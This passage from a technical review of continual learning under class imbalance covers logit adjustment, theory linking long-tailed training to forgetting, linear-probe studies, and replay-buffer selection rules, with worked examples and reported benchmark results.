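Pache and van Rossum tested this on MNIST, using 100 pictures of each of nine digits and a multiple of 100 for the tenth. The network had one hidden layer of 200 units and trained on one picture at a time. With ordinary training, accuracy on the frequent digit quickly became perfect, while accuracy on the other nine fell as the imbalance increased, even though the network made more updates in total. The memorised rule prevented part of this fall, and the pure rule prevented more of it.

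The advantage of the pure rule is partly an artefact of the small dataset. MNIST has only about 6,000 training pictures per digit, so above an imbalance of about 60 the frequent digit's pictures have to repeat. Under the memorised rule, the network updates again each time it sees a picture it once got wrong. Pache and van Rossum expect this to happen much less with natural data, and suggest clearing the memory occasionally.

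The pure rule stops training as soon as a picture is on the correct side of the boundary between two classes. This is a weakness because it leaves boundaries close to the training pictures. With small learning rates, the pure rule could not reach the highest test accuracies on ordinary MNIST, but the memorised rule could.

Neither rule is easy to use with modern image networks, because these usually train on batches, and a batch needs an update if it contains even one mistake. At 95% accuracy, a random batch of 32 pictures has only a 19% chance of containing no mistakes. When Pache and van Rossum trained a network on CIFAR-10 from scratch, the memorised rule saved no updates, because the network got almost every picture wrong at first. In a network that already knew seven of the ten classes, the rule roughly halved the number of updates needed to learn the other three, but accuracy on old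 and new classes changed in almost the same way as without it. Those classes were balanced, so the only test of the rule with unequal frequencies is the one on MNIST.

### Where training on imbalanced data ends

Masking and mistake gating change individual training steps. In *A Theoretical Bridge Between Long-Tailed Recognition and Continual Learning*, Molahasani, Greenspan and Etemad (2023) instead examined the weights a model reaches, θ*, if it trains to a minimum on a fixed, imbalanced dataset. They compared these with θ_H*, the weights the same model would reach if it trained on the head classes alone.

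In the simplest case, there are k_H head classes of equal size and k_T smaller tail classes, also of equal size. If F is the imbalance factor, the average loss over the dataset is

L = (1 − ε)L_H + εL_T, where ε = k_T / (k_H F + k_T)

L_H and L_T are the average losses on head and tail pictures. With fifty classes in each group and an imbalance factor of 100, ε is 1/101, so L_T has about 1% of the weight in the loss.

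The theorem is that, when the imbalance factor F is large, the distance between θ* and θ_H* is at most a constant times 1/√F, written O(1/√F). Quadrupling a large F therefore halves the bound.

The proof has two steps. If L_H and L_T never differ by more than M, the full loss never differs from the head loss by more than εM. Training also includes a penalty of (μ/2)‖θ‖² on large weights, which makes both losses curve upwards at least at the rate μ in every direction. Two such functions that are nearly equal everywhere must have minima close together:

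‖θ* − θ_H*‖² ≤ 2εM/μ

Since ε shrinks like 1/F, the distance shrinks at least like 1/√F.

This version assumes a convex loss, which rules out deep networks. Molahasani and colleagues extend it to networks whose head loss grows, within some neighbourhood, at least as fast as the square of the distance to its nearest minimum. The bound then applies to the distance from the nearest head-only solution, of which there may be many. The gap M must also be finite. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so either the loss must be capped or the weights restricted.

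They then measured the distance directly. For logistic regression on long-tailed versions of MNIST, it was nearly linear in 1/√F, with an R² of at least 0.97 (1 is a perfect fit). For a deep network on CIFAR-100, R² was at least 0.98. These results are good evidence for the scaling over the range tested, but the theorem gives only an upper bound. With a fixed penalty and bounded gradients, a similar argument gives an upper bound proportional to 1/F, so at extreme imbalances the distance must eventually shrink faster than 1/√F.

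When classes within the head or tail differ in size, the bound depends on the tail's share of the pictures. In the exponential version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance factor of 100, the fifty smallest classes have about 9% of the pictures, compared with 1% in the two-size example. The square root of the tail's share is therefore about 0.3 instead of 0.1, which makes the bound about three times as loose if the constants are equal. If only the ten largest classes count as the head, the tail has 62% of the pictures and the bound is almost uninformative.

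A bound on the distance between two sets of weights does not directly give the accuracy on tail classes either, since a small change in weights can alter many predictions. The theorem also assumes a fixed dataset with every class available throughout, so it does not cover streams. It does show that a lean toward frequent classes can arise without any forgetting. Molahasani and colleagues use the theorem to motivate training on head classes first and tail classes afterwards.

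### The class prior

Bayes' rule combines the prior of a class, its probability before one looks at the picture, with the likelihood, which is how probable such a picture is if the class is correct:

P(class | picture) ∝ P(picture | class) × P(class)

The result on the left is the posterior, and it is what the softmax probabilities estimate after training with cross-entropy.

Suppose red vases are 100 times as common as fire extinguishers in the robot's training data. The camera records a blurry red object whose features are 20 times as likely for a fire extinguisher as for a vase. The odds are 100 to 20, or 5 to 1, in favour of the vase, so a well-trained network gives "vase" a probability of 83%. If the two classes were equally common, the odds would be 20 to 1 in favour of the fire extinguisher, a probability of 95%.

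Logits are on a logarithmic scale, so the effects of the evidence and the prior add instead of multiplying. The evidence favours the fire extinguisher by ln 20 = 3.0 and the prior favours the vase by ln 100 = 4.6, so the vase's logit is higher by 1.6. If the training proportions are known, subtracting the logarithm of each class's prior from its logit after training changes the prediction to the fire extinguisher without changing the network's weights.

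### When the lean is an error

Whether to make this correction depends on what the robot will meet and how serious its mistakes would be. If 1% of 10,000 vases and 20% of 100 fire extinguishers look like the blurry red object, that is 100 vases and 20 fire extinguishers.

| Answer for all such pictures | Mistakes out of 120 | Loss of accuracy on vases | Loss of accuracy on fire extinguishers | Loss of average class accuracy |
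|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase | 20 | 0 | 20 points | 10 points |
| Fire extinguisher | 100 | 1 point | 0 | 0.5 points |

Leaning toward frequent classes is optimal if test pictures follow the same proportions as the training data and all mistakes are equally bad. Removing the prior would then cause five times as many mistakes. But if each class counts equally, the lean does a great deal of harm. And if a user considers overlooking a fire extinguisher more than five times as bad as mistaking a vase for one, "fire extinguisher" is the better answer even at the natural frequencies.

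In a changing stream, the network's learned prior comes mostly from recent training. After a month without fire extinguishers, the network assigns them almost no probability, though they may make up one picture in a hundred over the year. That lean is an error by either standard, unless the next month will be like the last. A class that is common in the long run can lose probability in the same way while it is absent.

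Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Online Continual Learning via Logit Adjusted Softmax*, found such a recency effect even with replay. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 in ten experiences of ten classes and tested it on all hundred. With plain training, the network assigned every test picture to one of the last ten classes. With replay, it still assigned about 38% of the pictures to them, although only 10% belonged there.

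In their results on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which some species are far more common than others, the better method depended on how accuracy was measured. A method that trains only on stored pictures scored 5.0% on plain accuracy, against 4.7% for ordinary replay. When each species within an experience counted equally, ordinary replay scored higher, with 6.3% against 4.5%.

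### Removing the prior during training

Huang and colleagues build the correction into the loss. Their method, logit adjusted softmax, adds the logarithm of the estimated prior to each logit before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(oᵢ + τ log πᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ + τ log πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the current estimate of class i's prior, and τ, normally 1, sets the strength of the adjustment. The adjustment already accounts for how common each class is, so the raw logits oᵢ only have to represent the evidence from the picture. At test time, the network uses the raw logits.

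The justification is a theorem that choosing the class with the highest likelihood minimises the class-balanced error (100% minus average class accuracy), whatever the priors are. For a stream, Huang and colleagues add the condition that the distribution of pictures within each class stays the same over time, so umbrellas can become more or less frequent as long as their appearance doesn't change.

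They combine the method with replay. For each step, the learner

1. takes a batch of new pictures and draws an equally large batch from the buffer;
2. counts how often each class occurs in the last l pairs of batches, and divides by the total to get π;
3. computes the logits and adds τ log π;
4. takes one gradient step on the cross-entropy loss and updates the buffer.

In the fifth experience of a CIFAR-10 stream, for example, each of the two new classes makes up about a quarter of the training pictures, and each of the eight old ones about a sixteenth. The adjustment therefore adds ln 4 ≈ 1.4 more to the logit of a new class than to that of an old one. To reach the same loss on a picture of an old class, the network has to produce a logit for that class about 1.4 higher than it would without the adjustment.

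If a class does not occur in the window, its estimated prior is zero and the logarithm is minus infinity, which is the same as masking the class. By default the window is one batch of 32 new pictures and one batch of 32 stored pictures. When the buffer covers 90 old classes evenly, about 63 of them will be missing from any pair of batches. The method therefore masks most old classes at each step and compares the others with the new ones, and the set of masked classes changes from step to step.

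The next table compares the final accuracy of logit adjustment with that of other ways of correcting imbalance. Huang and colleagues added each of them to replay with 1,000 stored pictures.

| Correction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 16.5% | 11.0% |
| Output weight vectors of equal length | 46.1% | 16.6% | 11.0% |
| Larger loss for rarer classes | 48.1% | 18.8% | 11.1% |
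| Leaving out some new pictures | 48.2% | 18.9% | 13.4% |
| Drawing more stored pictures | 53.6% | 23.4% | 15.0% |
| Logit adjustment | 55.3% | 25.7% | 15.5% |

Drawing more stored pictures achieves most of the same gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from balance itself. Logit adjustment takes less time, adding about 7% to the training time of ordinary replay in one comparison.

Weighting the loss can in principle remove the prior, because weights inversely proportional to the class shares make the average loss equivalent to that for balanced data. Huang and colleagues argue that it cannot, but the weak results in the table may instead reflect how such weights behave during a single pass through a limited dataset.

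Correcting the recent prior also raised accuracy in longer streams. With 20,000 stored images, accuracy rose from 31.8% to 39.3% on 900 ImageNet classes that arrived in ninety experiences. On iNaturalist it rose from 4.7% to 8.1%, and from 6.3% to 8.6% when all species counted equally.

In one test, half of the CIFAR-100 classes appeared in all ten experiences, each with 410 pictures in one experience and 10 in each of the others. Replay reached 19.6%, the best competing method 21.9% and logit adjustment 24.9%. But every class had 500 pictures over the whole stream, so the test concerns shifting proportions more than lasting differences in frequency.

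### How the estimate of the prior affects the result

The choice of estimate made a large difference in a CIFAR-100 stream with 2,000 stored images. Forgetting here means the average drop from peak accuracy, in percentage points.

| Prior used in the loss | Final accuracy | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.4% | 29.1 |
| Random numbers | 20.6% | 23.5 |
| True mix of current stream and buffer | 22.1% | 14.2 |
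| Share in the latest batches, rarer classes masked | 22.7% | 2.7 |
| Share in the latest batches | 27.0% | 10.7 |

The fourth row shows an extreme version that masks a class, leaving it out of the comparison, whenever it is rarer than the correct one. New pictures then hardly affect the old classes, so forgetting almost disappears, but accuracy is more than four points lower than in the normal version. A network can show little forgetting because it never learned to tell old and new classes apart.

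Surprisingly, the true proportions did worse than counts from 64 pictures. Huang and colleagues suspect that the network responds more to the classes in recent batches than to the overall mix. The partial masking that comes with a short window may also contribute.

Lengthening the window made little difference over a wide range. The recommended window is short for streams that change quickly and longer for slower streams. Accuracy was best with τ around 1, and higher values reduced forgetting further but lowered accuracy.

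Very small batches are a problem for logit adjustment. With one new and one stored picture per step, at most two classes have a prior above zero, and it reached 36.9% on CIFAR-10, slightly less than the 39.3% of ordinary replay. With four stored pictures per step, it was ahead again, with 66.4% compared with 62.4% for ordinary replay.

Without replay, old classes are always missing from the window, and the method becomes pure masking. In this setting it reached 48.4% accuracy on MNIST, compared with 45.7% for the labels trick, an earlier form of masking, and 19.8% for two standard methods for protecting old knowledge. Adjusting for the prior cannot make up for the missing comparisons between classes that never occur together in training.

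### Shifted outputs and lost features

Removing the prior helps only if the features still contain evidence about the class. In the example of the blurry red object, the features favoured the fire extinguisher by 20 to 1. If the network has never learned the features that distinguish fire extinguishers from vases, or has lost them, the evidence might be 1 to 1. Equal priors would then give each class 50%, and any further adjustment would raise accuracy on one class by lowering it on the other.

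Researchers use a linear probe to tell whether a network fails on old classes because of its features or its output layer. They freeze the feature extractor, train a new output layer on labelled pictures of the old classes, and test it. If the probe does well where the network's own output layer fails, the features are still usable. *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) defines representation forgetting as the change in the probe's accuracy when the network trains on a new task.

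Probes often do much better than the original output layer. *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023) reports this for CIFAR-10, and *Learn or Recall?* (2023) reports it for pre-trained language models that learned to sort users' requests into a growing set of categories. In the language models, the output layer produced high logits for new categories and low ones for old categories. Its accuracy on the old categories was almost zero, but probes still performed well. The weight vectors of the old categories had moved relative to the features. Subtracting one number per class would not fully undo this, because it changes only the biases.

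In *Heads collapse, features stay*, Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025) call failure at the output shallow forgetting and loss of usable features deep forgetting. They measured both with replay buffers of many sizes on CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and a dataset of bird species. Small buffers prevented deep forgetting, but shallow forgetting declined only slowly as the buffer grew. The gap between the two closed only when the buffer held nearly all past data.

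They attribute the gap to how little a few stored pictures reveal about a class. Many boundaries perfectly separate the stored pictures from those of other classes, but most of these boundaries leave some of the class's other pictures on the wrong side. Long training makes this worse, because the features of all training pictures in a class converge on nearly the same point. The output layer then gets no information about how widely the rest of the class is spread.

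When a class's share of the training data falls below a threshold, its features can also shrink toward zero and its output weights become uninformative, an effect known as minority collapse. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that replay avoids this if each batch represents old and new classes equally. Networks pre-trained at large scale showed almost no deep forgetting, even with very small replay buffers.

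Without replay, the features of old classes soon became hard to distinguish from those of classes the network had never learned. Some information remains in directions that current training does not use, but weight decay gradually shrinks it. In the theory of Lanzillotta and colleagues, each step multiplies the average of these leftover features by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, the average would halve about every 14,000 steps.

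Studies disagree about how much features survive. *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) cites the view that networks lose no information critical to old tasks. But *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) repeats an experiment in which a network learned CIFAR-100 in stages. Probe accuracy on the fifth group of classes rose when the network trained on them, then quickly fell back to its previous level.

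Both findings can be true. Suppose a probe scores 60% on a group of classes before the network trains on them, 75% just after and 60% later. The network has lost everything this training added to its features. Yet the probe still far outperforms an output layer that scores zero, because general features learned from other classes are enough to reach 60%. So a high probe score doesn't prove that the network has retained what it learned about a class.

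Probes also need labelled images of the old classes, often the full training set. They measure how well a new output layer could perform if trained on those images, which is better than a learner can do by adjusting its priors.

Most of this probing evidence comes from streams in which old classes do not return, so it does not show how the relative contributions of shifted outputs and lost features change with how often a class occurs. Probes on a stream with mixed class frequencies could test this by comparing, for each class, the accuracy of the original output layer, the same layer after removing the prior, and a new layer trained on the frozen features.

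## Which classes a replay buffer keeps

Replay can restore comparisons that masking removes, such as the one between red vases and fire extinguishers, but only for classes that have pictures in the buffer. The most common rule for filling the buffer treats all pictures alike, so rare classes get very little space.

### Reservoir sampling

Reservoir sampling keeps a uniform random sample of a stream without knowing how long the stream will be. For a buffer with M places, the learner

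1. stores every picture until the buffer is full;
2. from then on, draws a random whole number from 1 to n when picture number n arrives;
3. puts the new picture in the place with that number if the number is at most M, and discards it otherwise.

The new picture enters with probability M/n. It takes any given place with probability 1/n, so each stored picture survives with probability (n − 1)/n. If every earlier picture had a chance of M/(n − 1) of being in the buffer before this step, its chance afterwards is

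M/(n − 1) × (n − 1)/n = M/n

This equals the new picture's chance, so every picture in the stream is equally likely to be in the buffer, regardless of when it arrived.

The buffer therefore copies the stream's imbalance. Suppose the robot has seen 10,000 cups, 1,000 plates and 100 fire extinguishers, and its buffer can hold 1,000 pictures. On average it holds 901 cups, 90 plates and 9 fire extinguishers. If the robot replays ten random stored pictures at each training step, only about 9% of the steps include a fire extinguisher. A class with just five pictures in the stream would have a 62% chance of being missing from the buffer.

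Kim, Jeong and Kim (2020), in *Imbalanced Continual Learning with Partitioning Reservoir Sampling*, measured how much networks forget under reservoir sampling. Their COCOseq stream has 70 object classes in four experiences, and each photograph can have several labels. Majority classes have more than 900 training pictures, minority classes have fewer than 200, and moderate classes fall in between. On a scale where 100 means complete forgetting, a network with a reservoir buffer of 2,000 pictures had a forgetting score of 15 on majority classes, 33 on moderate ones and 56 on minority ones.

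Kim and colleagues attribute this pattern to the imbalance in the buffer. But they found nearly the same pattern, with scores of 24, 35 and 56, for elastic weight consolidation, which limits changes to important weights instead of replaying pictures. So an unbalanced buffer can't be the only reason that tail classes suffer more.

### Equal shares for all classes

Class-balancing reservoir sampling, which Chrysakis and Moens introduced in 2020, tries to give all classes the same number of places. A class counts as full if it has, or has ever had, the most pictures in the buffer. The learner again stores everything until the buffer is full. For each later picture, it then

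- overwrites a random picture from the largest class, if the new picture's class is not full;
- overwrites a random picture from the same class with probability m/n, if that class is full, where m is the number of its pictures in the buffer and n the number seen so far.

If the robot sees all its cups first, they fill the buffer. Plates then replace cups until there are 500 of each. Each fire extinguisher replaces a cup or a plate, so the buffer ends with 450 cups, 450 plates and all 100 fire extinguishers. The probability m/n keeps the stored cups a random sample of all cups, just as reservoir sampling does for the whole stream. Chrysakis and Moens proved that a class with fewer pictures than an equal share of the buffer keeps all of them.

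The definition of a full class could cause problems when classes return later in the stream. If a stream begins with 20 fire extinguishers, that class briefly has the most stored pictures, so it counts as full for good. Any fire extinguishers that arrive after the buffer has filled can only overwrite earlier ones. Marking classes as full only once the buffer has filled would avoid this. Chrysakis and Moens presented each class in a single block, so their experiments did not test returning classes.

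They combined the rule with weighted replay, which draws each stored picture with a probability inversely proportional to the number of stored pictures in its class, so every class is equally likely to supply the next picture. With the reservoir buffer of 901, 90 and 9, weighted replay draws each fire extinguisher picture 100 times as often as each cup picture.

The next table gives average accuracy on balanced test sets after training on streams whose class sizes differed by a factor of up to 100. The buffer held up to 500 examples for the first two datasets and 1,000 for the others. All the replay methods used weighted replay. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes.

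| Storage rule | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 10.1% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 1.0% |
| Store each new picture with 50% probability | 37.8% | 38.9% | 52.1% | 25.8% |
| Reservoir sampling | 67.9% | 64.1% | 54.7% | 28.1% |
| Keep pictures with diverse gradients | 74.2% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 23.0% |
| Class-balancing reservoir sampling | 83.3% | 75.0% | 73.4% | 40.2% |

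Class balancing took about as long per batch as ordinary reservoir sampling, while the gradient-based rule took roughly ten times as long or more.

Chrysakis and Moens then separated the effect of storing pictures evenly from the effect of replaying them evenly.

| Storage and replay | MNIST, 1,000 places | CIFAR-10, 1,000 places | MNIST, 5,000 places | CIFAR-10, 5,000 places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
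| Reservoir, uniform replay | 71.3% | 54.2% | 77.9% | 68.7% |
| Reservoir, weighted replay | 76.3% | 56.7% | 86.3% | 73.1% |
| Balanced, uniform replay | 86.0% | 74.4% | 85.6% | 76.8% |
| Balanced, weighted replay | 86.1% | 73.7% | 90.3% | 78.3% |

With 1,000 places, the choice of which pictures to store matters far more than how often each is replayed. Replaying nine pictures of fire extinguishers often doesn't make up for the 91 the learner discarded. With 5,000 places, even a reservoir buffer holds a fair number of tail pictures, and on MNIST weighted replay alone helps about as much as balanced storage alone. A larger buffer can also make class-balanced storage less even, because the smallest classes run out of pictures while the others continue to grow, so weighted replay starts to help with balanced storage too.

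### Between proportional and equal shares

Kim and colleagues place both rules on one scale. If class i has had nᵢ pictures so far, its target share of the buffer is

pᵢ = nᵢ^ρ / Σⱼ nⱼ^ρ

Shares are proportional to the counts when ρ = 1, as in reservoir sampling, and equal when ρ = 0. Negative values give rare classes more than an equal share. The table shows the formula's targets for the robot's 10,000 cups, 1,000 plates and 100 fire extinguishers. In the last column, any places that fire extinguishers cannot fill go to the other classes in proportion to their own targets.

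| ρ | Cups | Plates | Fire extinguishers | What the buffer can hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 901 | 90 | 9 | 901, 90, 9 |
| 0.5 | 706 | 223 | 71 | 706, 223, 71 |
| 0 | 333 | 333 | 333 | 450, 450, 100 |
| −0.2 | 196 | 311 | 493 | 348, 552, 100 |
| −1 | 9 | 90 | 901 | 82, 818, 100 |

In this example, negative values of ρ don't help the rarest class, because the buffer already holds all of that class's pictures at ρ = 0. They only move places in the buffer from cups to plates.

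Partitioning reservoir sampling, the algorithm that Kim and colleagues built on this formula, updates the targets as the counts change. For pictures with a single label, it accepts a new picture of class i with probability Mpᵢ/nᵢ, the class's target number of places divided by the number of its pictures seen so far. If the buffer is full, it picks a class that exceeds its target, strongly favouring the one with the largest excess, and removes a picture from that class.

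Pictures with several labels complicate both steps because a photograph of, say, a cup beside a fire extinguisher counts toward two targets. The algorithm accepts such a picture at a rate set mainly by its rarest label. When it has to remove a picture, it looks for pictures whose labels are all above their targets, then removes the one that brings the buffer closest to the targets.

This table compares results on COCOseq. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of true labels that the network finds with the share of its predicted labels that are correct. Shuffled training here is a single pass through all the data.

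| | Majority | Moderate | Minority | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, reservoir | 67.0 | 47.8 | 14.5 | 47.5 |
| F1, partitioning | 65.4 | 52.5 | 34.5 | 53.2 |
| F1, shuffled training | 72.9 | 53.2 | 12.7 | 51.2 |
| Forgetting, reservoir | 15.0 | 32.8 | 55.6 | 32.2 |
| Forgetting, partitioning | 22.0 | 27.2 | 26.2 | 25.6 |

Partitioning lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on the majority classes and raised it by 20 on the minority classes, where it also far exceeded shuffled training. A single shuffled pass shows each minority-class image once, whereas a buffer can replay it many times. Kim and colleagues kept ρ between −0.2 and 0.2, and accuracy gradually declined as they moved further from equal shares in either direction.

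Equal shares may not be quite the best choice, though. In *Online Continual Learning from Imbalanced Data with Kullback-Leibler-loss based replay buffer updates*, Nikoloutsopoulos, Koutsopoulos and Titsias used the same power formula with a different replacement rule. Their algorithm swaps each new picture for one from whichever class would bring the buffer's class mix closest to the target, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

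With uniform replay, the best exponent was always negative, between −0.05 and −0.5. On Fashion-MNIST with 2,000 places, it raised accuracy from 76.9% with class-balancing reservoir sampling to 81.1%, and on CIFAR-10 from 69.5% to 72.8%. On MNIST the difference was only 0.1 points. With weighted replay, the gain shrank to about one point on Fashion-MNIST and almost nothing on CIFAR-10, so a negative exponent seems to have partly the same effect as weighting. Nikoloutsopoulos and colleagues selected the best of sixteen exponents by test accuracy, which makes the gains look larger than they would be if a learner had to choose its exponent in advance.

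### Counting appearances instead of pictures

These rules all count pictures, so they would treat the earlier kettles and umbrellas alike, although kettles appear in fifty experiences and umbrellas in only two. In 2023, Hemati and colleagues argued that a buffer should favour classes that the stream itself seldom repeats. Their frequency-aware buffer

1. adds one to the count of every class present in the current experience;
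2. sets each class's share of the buffer proportional to 1 divided by its count;
3. gives places that a rare class cannot fill to the more frequent classes.

With 1,000 places, the target would be 962 umbrellas and 38 kettles, whereas equal shares would give 500 of each.

The difference is also large in the mixed CIFAR-100 streams described earlier, where ninety classes appear in every experience and ten appear in only one experience out of ten. With a buffer of 2,000 pictures, reservoir sampling would keep about 22 pictures of each frequent class and 2 of each infrequent one. Equal shares would give every class 20. The frequency-aware rule aims for roughly 11 pictures of each frequent class and 105 of each infrequent one, so the ten infrequent classes get just over half of the buffer.

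Missing-class accuracy, which in this stream measures almost only the infrequent classes, rose accordingly, from 5.0% with plain training to 11.4% with a reservoir buffer, 30.9% with equal shares and 52.2% with frequency-aware shares. But average class accuracy only increased from 58.0% with plain training to 60.8% with frequency-aware shares. Nine of the hundred classes were missing, and their average gain of 47 points would alone have raised the overall average by 4.2 points, so the other classes must have lost about 1.5 points on average.

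The rule cannot distinguish an infrequent class from a new one. Suppose 99 classes have appeared 400 times each when another class arrives for the first time. The formula would give the new class 80% of the buffer, even if it appears in every later experience. Step 3 limits the damage, because the class has pictures from only one experience, but its target stays too large until its count catches up.

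### What infrequent classes gain and others lose

Hemati and colleagues also combined the three buffers with two other replay methods. ER-ACE masks absent classes when the network trains on new pictures, but includes all classes seen so far when it trains on stored ones. Dark experience replay (DER) also trains the network to reproduce the outputs it gave for each picture when that picture entered the buffer. The table of CIFAR-100 results gives missing-class accuracy first and average class accuracy second, both in per cent.

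| Method and buffer | 10% of classes infrequent | 30% infrequent | 50% infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 5.0 / 58.0 | 7.3 / 49.0 | 8.0 / 40.8 |
| Replay, reservoir | 11.4 / 57.7 | 16.7 / 51.1 | 20.5 / 45.6 |
| Replay, equal shares | 30.9 / 59.5 | 34.5 / 55.3 | 35.7 / 52.0 |
| Replay, frequency-aware | 52.2 / 60.8 | 44.7 / 57.8 | 40.9 / 54.2 |
| ER-ACE, reservoir | 23.2 / 60.2 | 27.7 / 56.0 | 33.2 / 52.2 |
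| ER-ACE, equal shares | 52.1 / 61.2 | 50.7 / 60.3 | 52.4 / 58.2 |
| ER-ACE, frequency-aware | 75.3 / 60.7 | 65.3 / 58.8 | 59.4 / 56.0 |
| DER, reservoir | 21.0 / 62.6 | 25.4 / 56.7 | 30.7 / 52.7 |
| DER, equal shares | 45.3 / 65.5 | 44.9 / 62.0 | 48.8 / 60.5 |
| DER, frequency-aware | 53.8 / 66.1 | 51.2 / 63.4 | 52.3 / 61.3 |

The frequency-aware buffer always gives the best missing-class accuracy. Its lead over equal shares shrinks as more classes become infrequent, because the extra space is divided among more classes. If all classes were infrequent, the two rules would allocate space identically.

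Hemati and colleagues write that their buffer helps infrequent classes without losing accuracy on frequent ones. This is roughly right for ordinary replay and DER on CIFAR-100. With ER-ACE, however, equal shares give higher average accuracy in all three streams, by 0.5 to 2.2 points. In the stream with 10% infrequent classes, accuracy on the classes present, calculated from the two averages, is about 62% with equal shares and 59% with frequency-aware shares. Combining ER-ACE with frequency-aware shares overcorrects, since the infrequent classes reach 75%, well above the frequent ones.

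The class prior may explain this. ER-ACE compares old and new classes only through the stored pictures, and the frequency-aware buffer holds about ten times as many pictures of each infrequent class as of each frequent one. The network may therefore learn to favour classes that are rare in the stream. Correcting for the buffer's class mix in the loss would test this, but Hemati and colleagues didn't try it.

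On Tiny ImageNet, with 4,000 places for 200 classes, the results are less favourable to replay.

| Method and buffer | 10% of classes infrequent | 30% infrequent | 50% infrequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 2.0 / 33.5 | 2.0 / 29.1 | 2.0 / 24.0 |
| Replay, reservoir | 3.7 / 31.8 | 4.4 / 28.1 | 6.0 / 24.0 |
| Replay, equal shares | 10.4 / 32.2 | 10.0 / 28.8 | 11.0 / 26.0 |
| Replay, frequency-aware | 22.0 / 33.0 | 15.3 / 30.4 | 13.6 / 27.0 |
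| ER-ACE, reservoir | 6.0 / 26.0 | 7.4 / 23.4 | 9.0 / 22.8 |
| ER-ACE, equal shares | 19.7 / 25.7 | 18.3 / 24.7 | 17.9 / 23.8 |
| ER-ACE, frequency-aware | 37.6 / 24.3 | 28.0 / 22.2 | 23.8 / 23.9 |
| DER, reservoir | 2.3 / 27.8 | 4.2 / 26.2 | 5.4 / 23.6 |
| DER, equal shares | 10.9 / 31.5 | 11.4 / 28.6 | 12.3 / 26.9 |
| DER, frequency-aware | 16.9 / 31.4 | 13.2 / 28.2 | 13.3 / 26.6 |

With 10% of classes infrequent, plain training without replay has the highest average class accuracy, even though it gets only 2% right on missing classes. ER-ACE with the frequency-aware buffer gets 37.6% right on those classes, but its average is over nine points lower. Someone who needs the robot to recognise every object at least some of the time might still prefer ER-ACE with this buffer.

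### Looking for uncertain pictures

A learner could also try to favour tail classes indirectly. Liu, Liu and Cui (2024) observed in *Prior-free Balanced Replay* that the pictures a network forgets tend to lie near the boundaries between groups of classes and more often belong to tail classes, so they store pictures on which the network is uncertain.

To measure uncertainty, they run the network several times on the same picture, switching off different randomly chosen units each time. The uncertainty score is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If one run gives 90% to cup and 10% to plate and another gives the reverse, the averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each individual prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is 0.53. If both runs give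 50–50, the score is 0, because the two predictions are the same even though each is evenly split.

At the end of each experience, the learner sorts the new pictures by this score and tries to add them to the buffer in that order. Each picture enters with a probability that falls as the learner processes more pictures, and if it enters, it replaces a random stored picture. According to the text, the most uncertain pictures go first, but the printed formula selects the lowest score.

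On long-tailed CIFAR-10 with an imbalance factor of 100 and a replay buffer of only 200 images, keeping uncertain images instead of random ones raised the system's accuracy from 44.8% to 51.0%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 20.2% to 24.2%. But most of the system's advantage on CIFAR-10 depends on its output layer, a cosine classifier, which compares the directions of the feature and weight vectors and ignores their lengths.

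| Buffer | Ordinary output layer | Cosine classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 30.2% |
| Random pictures | 33.2% | 44.8% |
| Uncertain pictures | 33.7% | 51.0% |

With an ordinary output layer, uncertainty added only half a point, so the method is not a drop-in replacement for reservoir sampling. The experiments also did not compare it directly with equal class shares. Uncertainty is a crude proxy for rarity, because a common class can contain many hard pictures and a rare class many easy ones.

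### Covering each class

Shanbhag, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *CARES*, choose pictures that represent the variety within each class. A separate network, which never changes during the stream, turns each picture into a feature vector. At the end of an experience, the learner pools the stored pictures with a sample of the new ones, divides the buffer equally between classes and selects pictures within each class to maximise

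F(S) = Σᵢ maxⱼ [sⱼ · sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)]

Here i runs over all candidates and j over the selected pictures S. The function sim measures how similar two feature vectors are, and the weight sⱼ is lower for pictures in unusually crowded or empty regions.

For example, a class might contain pictures of three nearly identical mugs and one teacup, all with equal weights. Any two mugs have a similarity of 0.9, a mug and the teacup have a similarity of 0.4, and each picture has a similarity of 1 with itself. Selecting a mug gives a total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 3.2. Adding a second mug raises this by only 0.1, whereas adding the teacup raises it by 0.6. The algorithm makes such choices one at a time until it has filled the class's share.

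Shanbhag and colleagues tested the parts separately on CIFAR-100, split into twenty experiences of five classes each. The buffer could hold 100 pictures, so by the end it had room for only one per class. During testing, the network was given the group of five classes each picture came from, which makes the task much easier.

| Choice of pictures | Balanced stream | Imbalanced stream | Stream with wrong labels |
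|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.0% | 44.7% | 58.8% |
| Coverage and density, all classes together | 59.8% | 46.7% | 60.7% |
| Random, equal class shares | 59.5% | 52.9% | 59.4% |
| Coverage, equal class shares | 60.0% | 55.1% | 61.4% |
| Coverage and density, equal class shares | 61.5% | 54.9% | 62.1% |

Equal class shares provide about 8 of the 10 points that the full method gains on the imbalanced stream. Choosing examples at random within equal shares also beats the strongest competing selector, which reached 47.3% with an optimisation that needs much more computation. Coverage adds another two points, and the density weights make no clear difference on this stream.

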